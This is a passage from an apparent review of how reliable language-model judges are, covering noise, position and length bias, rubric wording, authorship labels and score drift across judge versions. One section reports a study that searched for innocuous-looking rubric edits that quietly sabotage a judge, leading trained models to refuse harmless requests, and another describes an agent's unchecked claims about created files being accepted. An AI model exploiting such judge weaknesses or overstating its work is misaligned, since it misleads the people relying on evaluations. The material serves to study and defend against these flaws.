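| Correlation with human average, writing tasks | 0.156 | 0.132 |
| Average score compared with people's | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama repeated its own scores more often but matched people's scores less closely. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, which is very high for a set that includes writing. The judges' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with the human average, so the judges probably share some errors. Stronger judges would probably do better. The writing result rests on only 60 answers. The correlations also pool answers to different questions, whereas correlations within a single prompt matter more for choosing among drafts.

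Norman and colleagues tested much stronger judges, including models released in early 2026. They found that 85% raw agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. All the judgments were pairwise, so the results do not measure the reliability of a score from 1 to 10.

Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (first, second or tie). But correcting for chance would only lower 0.85 to 0.78. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties. The older figures from Zheng and colleagues, which include ties, fit this explanation. If chance agreement is one third, GPT-4's 66% agreement with experts gives a kappa of 0.49, and the experts' 63% agreement with one another gives about 0.45. So a kappa near 0.48 is low partly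 because people disagree about these answers.

Judges' results on one test poorly predicted their results on another. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

The two stable but position-biased judges from the first section often changed their verdicts when the same answers appeared in the opposite order. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992), yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of pairs there and 37% on JudgeBench. For Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988), the figures were 12% and 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both stable and little affected by order, with a test–retest reliability of 0.977 and changed verdicts on only 2–4% of pairs.

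Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders, and report how far the first position's win rate is from 50%.
3. Repeat each judgment at least three times at temperature 0, with the software's cache of earlier replies turned off.
4. Use at least two test sets, one labelled by preference and one by correctness.
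5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 10 percentage points before calling the judge reliable.

The second and fifth checks don't apply to pointwise scoring, where the judge scores one answer at a time. Pointwise scoring instead needs a check on how harsh or lenient the judge is, such as comparing its average score with the human average on the same drafts.

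### Separating the judge from the drafts

Because an ICC depends on the drafts as well as the judge, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, published in February 2026, tries to separate the two. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the properties of exam questions together. In this study, drafts take the place of students, and different wordings of the judge's prompt take the place of exam questions. The probability that a draft scores k or higher is:

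P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the draft's underlying quality, and the cut point βₖ is the quality at which a draft has an even chance of scoring at least k. A larger α makes the score respond more sharply to quality. For a draft 0.5 above the cut point, the probability of scoring at least k is 0.73 if α is 2 but only 0.56 if α is 0.5. Each wording has its own α and cut points, while θ stays the same across wordings. The model estimates θ from the judge's scores alone, so a bias that appears under every wording also shifts the estimate of θ.

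The study ran seven judges at temperature 0 with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. It required a measure of how tightly each score value groups drafts of similar quality to vary by no more than 10% across versions. It also required a marginal reliability of at least 0.7, meaning that at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality is not estimation error.

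No judge met both requirements on every criterion. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both when scoring the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and GPT-4o-mini met neither. Marginal reliability was only 0.34–0.53 across all seven judges for the yes-or-no criterion of whether a dialogue reply was understandable.

The study treats a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this figure, too, depends on how much the drafts vary. The study's own test of rating scales also counts against a fixed threshold, because switching from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised marginal reliability on three other dialogue criteria from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95, with the same seven models as judges.

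The judges' scores were highly reliable but did not agree closely with people's. Correlations between judge and human scores on the text tasks were about 0.2 to 0.5. For the coherence of summaries, each judge's quality estimates rose steadily with the human scores, but at different rates. The study concludes that judges and people respond to the same quality when rating coherence but use the scale differently.

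### Agreement on creative writing

Stories are a harder test because readers often disagree about them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, where users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The story with more votes counts as the better one. The researchers removed pairs with similar vote totals, kept only pairs in which the higher-voted story had been online for less time, and balanced the pairs by length.

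Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge at the time, picked the winner 73% of the time, and small open models did so 56–60% of the time. Judges trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, but asking them to reason first lowered their accuracy to 72%. Close pairs had been removed, and including them would probably lower all these figures.

The trained judges' advantage may not extend to AI-written text. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then used one of their trained judges to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Human readers preferred the judge's best story to its worst only 56.4% of the time.

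Newer off-the-shelf judges have not clearly done better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (June 2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues tested judges on creative writing in English and Chinese, showing each pair in both orders. The judges matched human preferences on about 51–64% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 reached 53% with a plain prompt and 57% with a rubric, but a rubric made almost no difference or slightly lowered accuracy for most of the other judges. The stories and human labels differ from LitBench's, so the lower figures don't mean judges have become worse.

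Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge that rated stories on specific measures of quality and diversity matched the combined human verdict 89.9% of the time on 100 samples, while people matched one another 91.6% of the time. Averages over many stories also agree better with human ratings than single scores do. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but their correlations with human ratings of individual stories are moderate to weak.

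### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging k independent scores divides the noise variance by k and leaves the differences between drafts unchanged. If r is the reliability of one score, the reliability of the average follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the headache drafts, the variance between drafts was 3.67 and the noise variance 1.33. Averaging four scores cuts the noise to 0.33, so reliability rises from 0.73 to 3.67 / 4.00, or 0.92, which is also what the formula gives. Applied to the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it predicts:

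| Scores averaged | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The formula also applies to human raters. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one person's rating had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion. The researchers used the average of three raters as their reference, and the formula predicts a reliability of 0.74 to 0.78 for that average.

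Reliability sets an upper limit on how well a judge's scores can correlate with human ones, provided that the errors in the two sets are independent:

highest possible correlation = √(judge reliability × human reliability)

If human ratings were perfectly reliable, a single GPT-4o-mini score, which has a reliability of 0.58, could have a correlation with them of at most √0.58, or 0.76. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.75, this limit falls to 0.66, and averaging ten judge scores raises it to 0.84. Bias can keep the actual correlation far below the limit.

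Averaging repeated scores multiplies their correlation with human ratings by the square root of the factor by which reliability increases. Suppose single scores with a reliability of 0.58 correlate with human ratings at 0.40. An average of ten would correlate at 0.51, and more repeats could raise that to at most 0.53. Tiwari's Llama judge would gain almost nothing from averaging, because its scores hardly varied from run to run.

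Sunkavalli's essay scores show how much error can remain. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the variance between repeated runs was 1,877. Differences in severity between judges added 4,048, and judges' consistent disagreements about particular essays and exam questions added another 3,716. Repeating the same judge reduces only the 1,877:

| Scores averaged | Noise variance | Other variance | Typical error |
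|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,877 | 7,764 | 98 points |
| 3 | 626 | 7,764 | 92 points |
| 10 | 188 | 7,764 | 89 points |
| No limit | 0 | 7,764 | 88 points |

The typical error is the square root of the total variance. It measures how far one judge's score falls from the average of many such judges, so it excludes any bias they all share. Averaging several different judges would also reduce the 7,764, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

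Removing a judge's bias requires some drafts with human scores. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with human scores on 100 essays, then subtracted the average difference from the judge's scores on other essays. This reduced the typical gap between judge and human scores from 191 to 160 points. Part of the remaining gap was probably noise in the human scores, and part was judges' disagreement with people about particular essays, which a single correction for severity can't remove.

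## How wording changes the score

A judge's reply depends on all the text in its prompt, so rewording either the instructions or the draft can change the score. A developer can use the same instructions for every draft, but the drafts themselves differ in wording, so a judge's bias toward certain styles can determine which one scores highest.

### Rewording the rubric

Editing the criteria can affect scores more than changing the score range, because it may change what the judge measures. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one judge with two rubrics as two evaluators. In its example, a shop requires customers to return electronics within 30 days. If the only criteria are that a reply be "helpful, factual, and clear", the judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that wrongly states a 60-day limit.

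Rewording a rubric can also change scores, even when its meaning stays the same. Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing reusable rubrics and measured the rank correlation between scores under each rubric and scores under paraphrases of it. The best method reached 0.70. Noise probably explains part of the gap between 0.70 and 1, because even with the most consistent rubrics, the winner of a comparison changed in 13.9% of repeat runs.

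Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested whether the usual check on a new rubric would catch a harmful edit. Developers typically check a rubric by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a benchmark. They then use the rubric on other material (the target domain), where they may have no labels. The researchers ran an automated search for natural-looking rubrics that kept the judge's accuracy on the benchmark but lowered it on the target domain. The judge, Qwen3-14B, picked the better of two answers.

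| Test (benchmark and target) | Benchmark accuracy, original → edited rubric | Target accuracy, original → edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

The largest drop, 27.9 percentage points, left the judge little better than chance. It is the worst result of a deliberate search, so it isn't an estimate of the harm from routine editing. Two of the study's comparison methods are closer to routine editing. Refining rubrics only to raise benchmark accuracy changed target accuracy by between −4.7 and +2.4 points, and generating new rubrics without performance feedback lowered it by 2.1 to 4.7 points.

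The damage did not show up in the benchmark score because the score is the number of correct verdicts on a fixed set of pairs, and many weightings of the criteria can produce the same number. If an edit gives brevity more weight, verdicts stay correct wherever the shorter answer is better, and errors appear only where the user needs the fuller one. In one of the study's cases, the edited rubric led the judge to prefer a minimal answer to a technical question. In another, refusing to engage counted as the safest response under the rubric, even to harmless requests.

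Reading the rubrics would not have exposed the problem either. In blind comparisons, people and two language models preferred the edited rubrics to the originals. The search targeted only Qwen3-14B, but the edits also made two other judges less accurate. On SafeRLHF-RMB, accuracy fell by 21.7 points for Gemma 3 27B and by 18.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, the model that had rewritten the rubrics during the search. Different judges made similar errors, so a majority vote of three reduced the 27.9-point drop only to 25.7. A second benchmark cut the drop on Ultra-Real from 9.5 points to 4.3 but made no difference on SafeRLHF-RMB.

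Ding and colleagues then trained one Llama 3 8B model on the judge's verdicts under the original rubric and another on its verdicts under the edited rubric, and used another judge to compare the two models. On target questions, the model trained with the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. It also lost on the benchmark questions, winning 43.1% and 33.7%, although the judge's benchmark accuracy had not fallen.

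This is possible because two sets of verdicts can be equally accurate but contain different errors. If the errors under the edited rubric mostly favour short answers, the policy learns to write short answers. In the study's examples, the trained models refused benign requests and gave one-token replies where a brief explanation would have been better.

### Harmless edits to the draft

Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, built the Judge Reliability Harness to test how judges respond to edits that don't change a draft's content. The software adds or removes blank lines, inserts extra spaces, indents lines, paraphrases the text, and writes longer and shorter versions with the same facts. None of these edits should affect the score. The software also submits identical copies to measure noise, and rewrites some answers to reverse the correct verdict.

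Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On school students' essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6, the averages across the four judges were:

| Change to the essay | Judge gave the expected score | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical copy) | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 1.30 |
| Spaces within lines | 52.5% | 0.50 |
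| Indentation | 40.0% | 0.68 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 0.83 |

The paper concludes that layout affects judges' scores more than paraphrasing does. The essay results support this only weakly, because the judges gave the expected score to few even of the identical copies. With about ten essays per test, most of the differences in the table could be noise. Blank lines are the most likely exception, because the average error with them was about half a point larger than for identical copies.

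The pattern was reversed on FORTRESS, a set of requests about national security and public safety, where the judges mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts. They gave the expected verdict for 83% of identical copies and 73–83% of answers with a changed layout, but only 58% of paraphrases. When the software rewrote answers to reverse the correct verdict, the judges got only half of them right.

No judge was reliable on every test set. Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest of the four, but it had the best average on FORTRESS and HarmBench (a set of harmful requests) and was within a point of the best on essays. More expensive judges are therefore not always less sensitive to wording.

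### High scores for ornate nonsense

GMA Network's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 report by the news agency AFP, describes an experiment with much larger edits than the small ones the harness tests. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated the literary quality of each version out of 10.

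The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. One contained the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found that the models consistently rated these versions higher, even with their reasoning features on. The report gives no average scores or number of trials, so the size of the effect is unclear. Low scores for the original sentences would be reasonable because they are dull, but high scores for text that makes almost no sense are harder to defend.

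Nonsense affected the models' assessments of arguments as well as their literary ratings. When Heilig added it to an argument, the assessment sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases may also have entered later training data. Either way, a model that learns to recognise published test phrases can still overrate new nonsense of the same kind.

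Other evidence suggests that judges do not simply reward unusual words. *What is Good?* (2026) degraded literary texts one feature at a time and had a DeepSeek model score the results. Damaging sentence structure lowered the scores most, while simplifying vocabulary lowered them only slightly. A second model showed the same pattern for structure. The judge may have recognised some of the original texts, which could have kept their scores up after the vocabulary changed. Heilig's phrases scored well despite their broken syntax, perhaps because the GPT models differ from DeepSeek's or because fragments that look deliberately poetic are not marked down.

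Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told AFP that people may not be so different, because almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) offers some support for this. People read ten stories that had won a flash fiction competition and ten that GPT-4o had written on similar premises, without knowing who had written them. They recognised GPT-4o's stories as kitschy even when they preferred them. If people like writing they consider kitsch, a judge trained to match their preferences may reward it too.

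Even if people and language-model judges are equally fallible, they pose different risks, because a single judge applies much the same taste to every draft while tastes vary within a group of readers. Shevlin himself warned that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation", citing academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

### Length

Length once looked like one of the strongest biases, with reports from 2023 attributing 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to it. Norman and colleagues instead found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 of their judges. But they used a single pairwise prompt, and a raw correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If the longer answers were also better on average, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation.

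Experiments that change the length of an answer better isolate the effect of length on its score, and they still find an effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, in at least one version of the test. Position bias had almost disappeared from the same judges.

The direction of the length bias depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges, including Llama, favoured expanded answers, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned slightly towards shorter answers at −0.12. All five judges preferred complete answers to truncated ones in 88–100% of pairs. Preferring the longer answer is correct in such cases, so a developer who always penalises length may remove useful information.

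*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) offers a likely explanation for some of the conflicting results. In its tests of fifteen judges, obvious filler lowered an answer's chances, and the judges favored answers that appeared to have more substance, though several of the stronger ones were close to neutral. In the headache example, draft B might lose points for repeating the advice about water, but its remarks on posture and screen glare look like substance and could raise its score whether or not this user needs them.

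### Authorship labels

A judge's verdict can also change when only the author label on a draft changes. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident in 99 styles. They chose 30 retellings and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models picked the passage that better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

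| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define the bias as the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. This combines the penalty for an "AI" label with the benefit of a "human" one. With correct labels, GPT-4's versions did 7.5 points worse among people and 19.6 points worse among the models than they did with no labels. Every model showed a larger bias than people did on average.

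The models' bias was about as large without Queneau's name in the labels as with it, so his fame probably doesn't explain the result. This held for the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the choice was between "an award-winning AI" and "a human". Running the models at temperature 0 made no difference either, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages from all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. An "AI" label can therefore work against a judge's tendency to favour its own model's writing. The labels also changed how evaluators justified their choices, with the same feature praised under one label and criticised under the other.

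These were pairwise choices about style, and the effect on a pointwise score could differ. In best-of-n selection, all the drafts come from one policy, so a label would probably affect them about equally. Labels matter more when a developer compares AI writing with human writing, and the simplest protection is to remove the labels before the text goes to the judge.

### Why a style preference matters more than noise

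Suppose a policy writes a plain draft that deserves a 7 and an ornate draft that deserves a 6. The judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The table shows how often the ornate draft would win if ornate writing had no effect on the judge's score, and if it raised the score by 1.5 points.

| Judge | One score per draft | Average of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
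| No style preference | 12% | less than 0.1% |
| Adds 1.5 points for ornate writing | 72% | 97% |

With the style preference, averaging makes the wrong choice nearly certain, because it removes the noise that sometimes let the better draft win.

Generating more drafts doesn't solve the problem either. If one draft in ten is ornate, a set of four contains at least one 34% of the time, and a set of sixteen does so 81% of the time. A larger set is also more likely to contain an excellent plain draft, but that draft has to be more than 1.5 points better than the ornate one to outscore it on average.

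Random errors in the scores favour different drafts on different prompts, so across many prompts they give no style an advantage. If a developer trains a policy on the scores, these errors largely cancel out over thousands of updates, but the extra points for ornate writing keep pushing the policy towards it. Heilig warned that such effects could pass through several versions of a model, because companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work during development.

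## Score drift when the judge model changes

Drift is a change in a judge's scores while the drafts, the prompt and the rubric stay the same. The usual cause is a new version of the judge model, and developers cannot always keep using the old one. *OneDayAgent* (2026) scored a run of its software agent in March 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which it could no longer use by July. The successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave the same run 77.3%, down from 80.4%. Part of the drop came from better judging, because the new judge checked that files existed where the old one had accepted the agent's claims.

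### Severity, compression and rank

Suppose an old judge scores five drafts, and three possible replacements score them again:

| Draft | Old judge | Severity shift | Compression | Rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| **Mean** | 6.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| **Highest score** | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 tie | 2 |
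| **Scores of 7 or more** | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

The severity shift leaves draft 1 on top but reduces the number of drafts that pass a fixed threshold of 7 from three to one. In training, a uniform shift can cancel out. Compression leaves four drafts tied, so the choice depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. The rank change makes best-of-n pick draft 2 without changing the mean or the set of drafts that pass the threshold. A developer who watches only the mean would therefore notice the severity shift but miss the rank change.

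### A replacement that collapsed the scale

Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, October 2026) tested three replacements of the judge model on machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions. They used open models with fixed weights, so nothing else about the judge could change unnoticed. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and the rank correlation is Kendall's tau.

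| Replacement | Shift in mean | Rank correlation, old and new | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be zero) | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A random selection would replace 70% of the top 30% on average, so a replacement rate of 59% is not far from chance.

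The new version accounts for only part of that turnover. Mistral-Small 3.1 was already a noisy judge, and running it a second time changed 38% of its top 30%. On the 220 proposals that every judge scored, the three replacements changed 34% to 52% of the selection, and Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 percentage points of Mistral's turnover to the new version. The 59% figure probably depends on which proposals the comparison includes and how the software breaks ties.

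The new Mistral model could still assess the proposals, but it failed when turning its assessments into scores. Its explanations were specific to each proposal, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed fewer for sound proposals than for flawed ones. Changing the temperature made no difference to the scores, but rewording the prompt restored part of their spread. On code reviews, the same model used its scale normally, with no more than 31% of scores on any one value.

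Newer judges were harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored a smaller set 0.42 higher than the cheaper V4 Flash did.

### Changed knowledge or a changed instrument

A new version might score a proposal differently because it has more information about the subject, or because its training data included the published paper. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had each version score a proposal with the rubric alone, then with a fixed set of facts that a third model had extracted from the proposal, and then with a short list of the proposal's defects. To check whether extra text changes the scores regardless of its content, they also supplied general facts about the field or a defect list from another proposal.

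The real facts reduced the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations across the Qwen and Gemma pairs, less than the irrelevant facts did. The defect lists narrowed the gap for Qwen but not in a planned replication on Mistral.

Zhang and Yang conclude that the measuring instrument changed. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. Its facts matched only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had confirmed, so expert-written evidence might still close the gap. The judges' explanations also changed. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, a third model classified 46% of Qwen's cases, 19% of Gemma's and 16% of Mistral's as the same assessment with a different number. In most of the other cases, the new version cited different defects.

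### Why recalibration cannot restore a collapsed scale

Recalibration converts one version's scores to the other's scale with a formula fitted on drafts that both have scored. In the five-draft example, adding two points undoes the severity shift. No formula can undo the compression, because it must convert every 7 to the same score and so can't separate draft 1 from draft 4. After the rank change, a formula that preserves the order of scores can't put draft 1 back above draft 2 either.

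Calibration error can be small just because the new scores barely vary. When Zhang and Yang converted old Mistral scores into new ones, their best formula was off by only 0.06 points on average, because nearly every proposal had the same new score and a constant prediction was nearly always right.

A small shift in the mean score can hide large changes, as the Gemma replacement shows. The new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. For both Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

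### Five version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, the source of the Portuguese essay scores in earlier sections, also compared judge versions. Sunkavalli preregistered it, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Agreement here is measured with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Version change | Average score (out of 1,000) | Agreement with human scores |
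|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five severity shifts were larger than chance would explain. Agreement rose in two cases and fell in two, and the Llama result was inconclusive. These results refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same.

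The largest shift was between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, where the average score fell by 133 points. The drop did not show up in the correlation with human scores, which rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. A school that changed judges this way between two years would see a sharp drop in scores even if its students wrote equally well in both. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, leaving a typical error of about 7 points.

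The audit also measured halo, the tendency for one trait to affect the scores for others, as when elegant sentences earn an essay a higher mark for its argument. It measured halo as the correlation that remains among a judge's scores on the five criteria after a statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality. Halo rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between the two Nova versions and fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between the two Llama versions. Nova 2 Lite agreed with people better than the earlier Nova model did, but its separate marks were less informative.

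Whether judges show more halo than people is unresolved. The planned comparison suggested that they do, but the judges scored Portuguese essays and the people scored English ones. When both scored the same English essays, the judges showed less halo. On one set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, the median judge had 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result and treats neither as final.

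Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16. This remedy may work best when judges do not write out their reasoning, as Sunkavalli's did not. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, separate calls lowered an accuracy measure by 3.0 points when the judges wrote rationales and by 0.2 when they did not.

All the judges in the audit ran on Amazon's hosting service, under names that the provider can reassign to a different model. The audit therefore cannot separate the model's effect on scores from that of the software that serves it. The provider also withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

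### Bigger judges, newer judges and juries

Pairwise verdicts can't become harsher or more lenient when the judge changes, but they can become more or less accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four test sets, three of them pairwise. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a reliable gain, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. On the pairwise sets, no MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 percentage points.

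Results averaged over many comparisons may stay about the same when the judge changes, even if individual verdicts differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges to predict the performance of 16 models, and swapping the judge changed the prediction error much less than switching from pairwise judgments to absolute scores did.

A jury, which takes a majority vote over several judgments, may do little to steady the verdict when they all come from the same model, because those judgments seem to share errors. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge up to five times per pair. With Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, three votes 47.5% and five votes 48.2%. This small gain is weak evidence of shared errors, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely, and five independent votes that were each right 46.3% of the time would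 produce a correct majority only 43% of the time. The results across all the single-model juries are stronger evidence. A prediction that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 points, while one that allowed for shared errors missed by less than 1.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both use a standard formula for how many independent votes a jury is worth:

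effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For repeated Qwen3 votes on LLMBar, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were worth little more than one. For MiniMax, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were worth about 1.3. Repeated votes from one model also give no protection against drift, because a new version of the model affects every vote.

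Mixing models helps less than you would expect from the number of judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On one test set, the nine models together were right 77.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 84.2% of the time. These tasks have fixed answers, so the figures for essays or advice could differ.

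A panel of judge models with more independent votes is not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that three strong judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were together worth 1.4 independent votes, while ten votes from five small open models were worth 3.75. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote was correct 93% of the time for the strong judges and 60% for the small models.

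### Did the judge change, or the system?

If a chatbot's average score falls from 7.8 to 7.2, either its answers have become worse or the judge has become harsher. The first precaution is to pin the judge by requesting a dated version or running a fixed copy of the weights. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. To catch such changes, *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked the fingerprint, an identifier that some providers return with each reply, on every call to its main judge. Where a provider returns no fingerprint, monitoring software can look for changes in the replies, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives.

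A developer who detects a change in the judge model still needs an anchor set to measure its effect on scores. An anchor set is a frozen collection of drafts that the judge scores again on a schedule. Because the drafts never change, any change in their scores beyond noise must come from the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point Opus shift required about 100.

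Zhang and Yang propose a check before deployment that uses 48 anchors, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed, and about 200 calls:

1. If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the judge barely separates sound drafts from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. If the two versions' rankings agree less than each version agrees with itself on a repeat run, score everything again or keep the old judge.
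3. If only the severity has moved, and more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change, recalibrate.

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and the second test may be too sensitive. Applied as written, it would have flagged the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which they diagnosed as only a severity shift. The anchors also understated that shift, with 12.5% of decisions changing, compared with 33% in the 220-proposal pool. Recalibration cut the pool's figure to 19%.

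Neither check is designed for a score that someone watches continuously. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, published a test for this in June 2026. Its inputs are:

- the running scores of the system's outputs, with an alarm for a fall in quality
- an anchor set with human scores (200 drafts in the main configuration)
- a re-scoring rate, such as one anchor after every five outputs
- a guard window, such as 300 outputs

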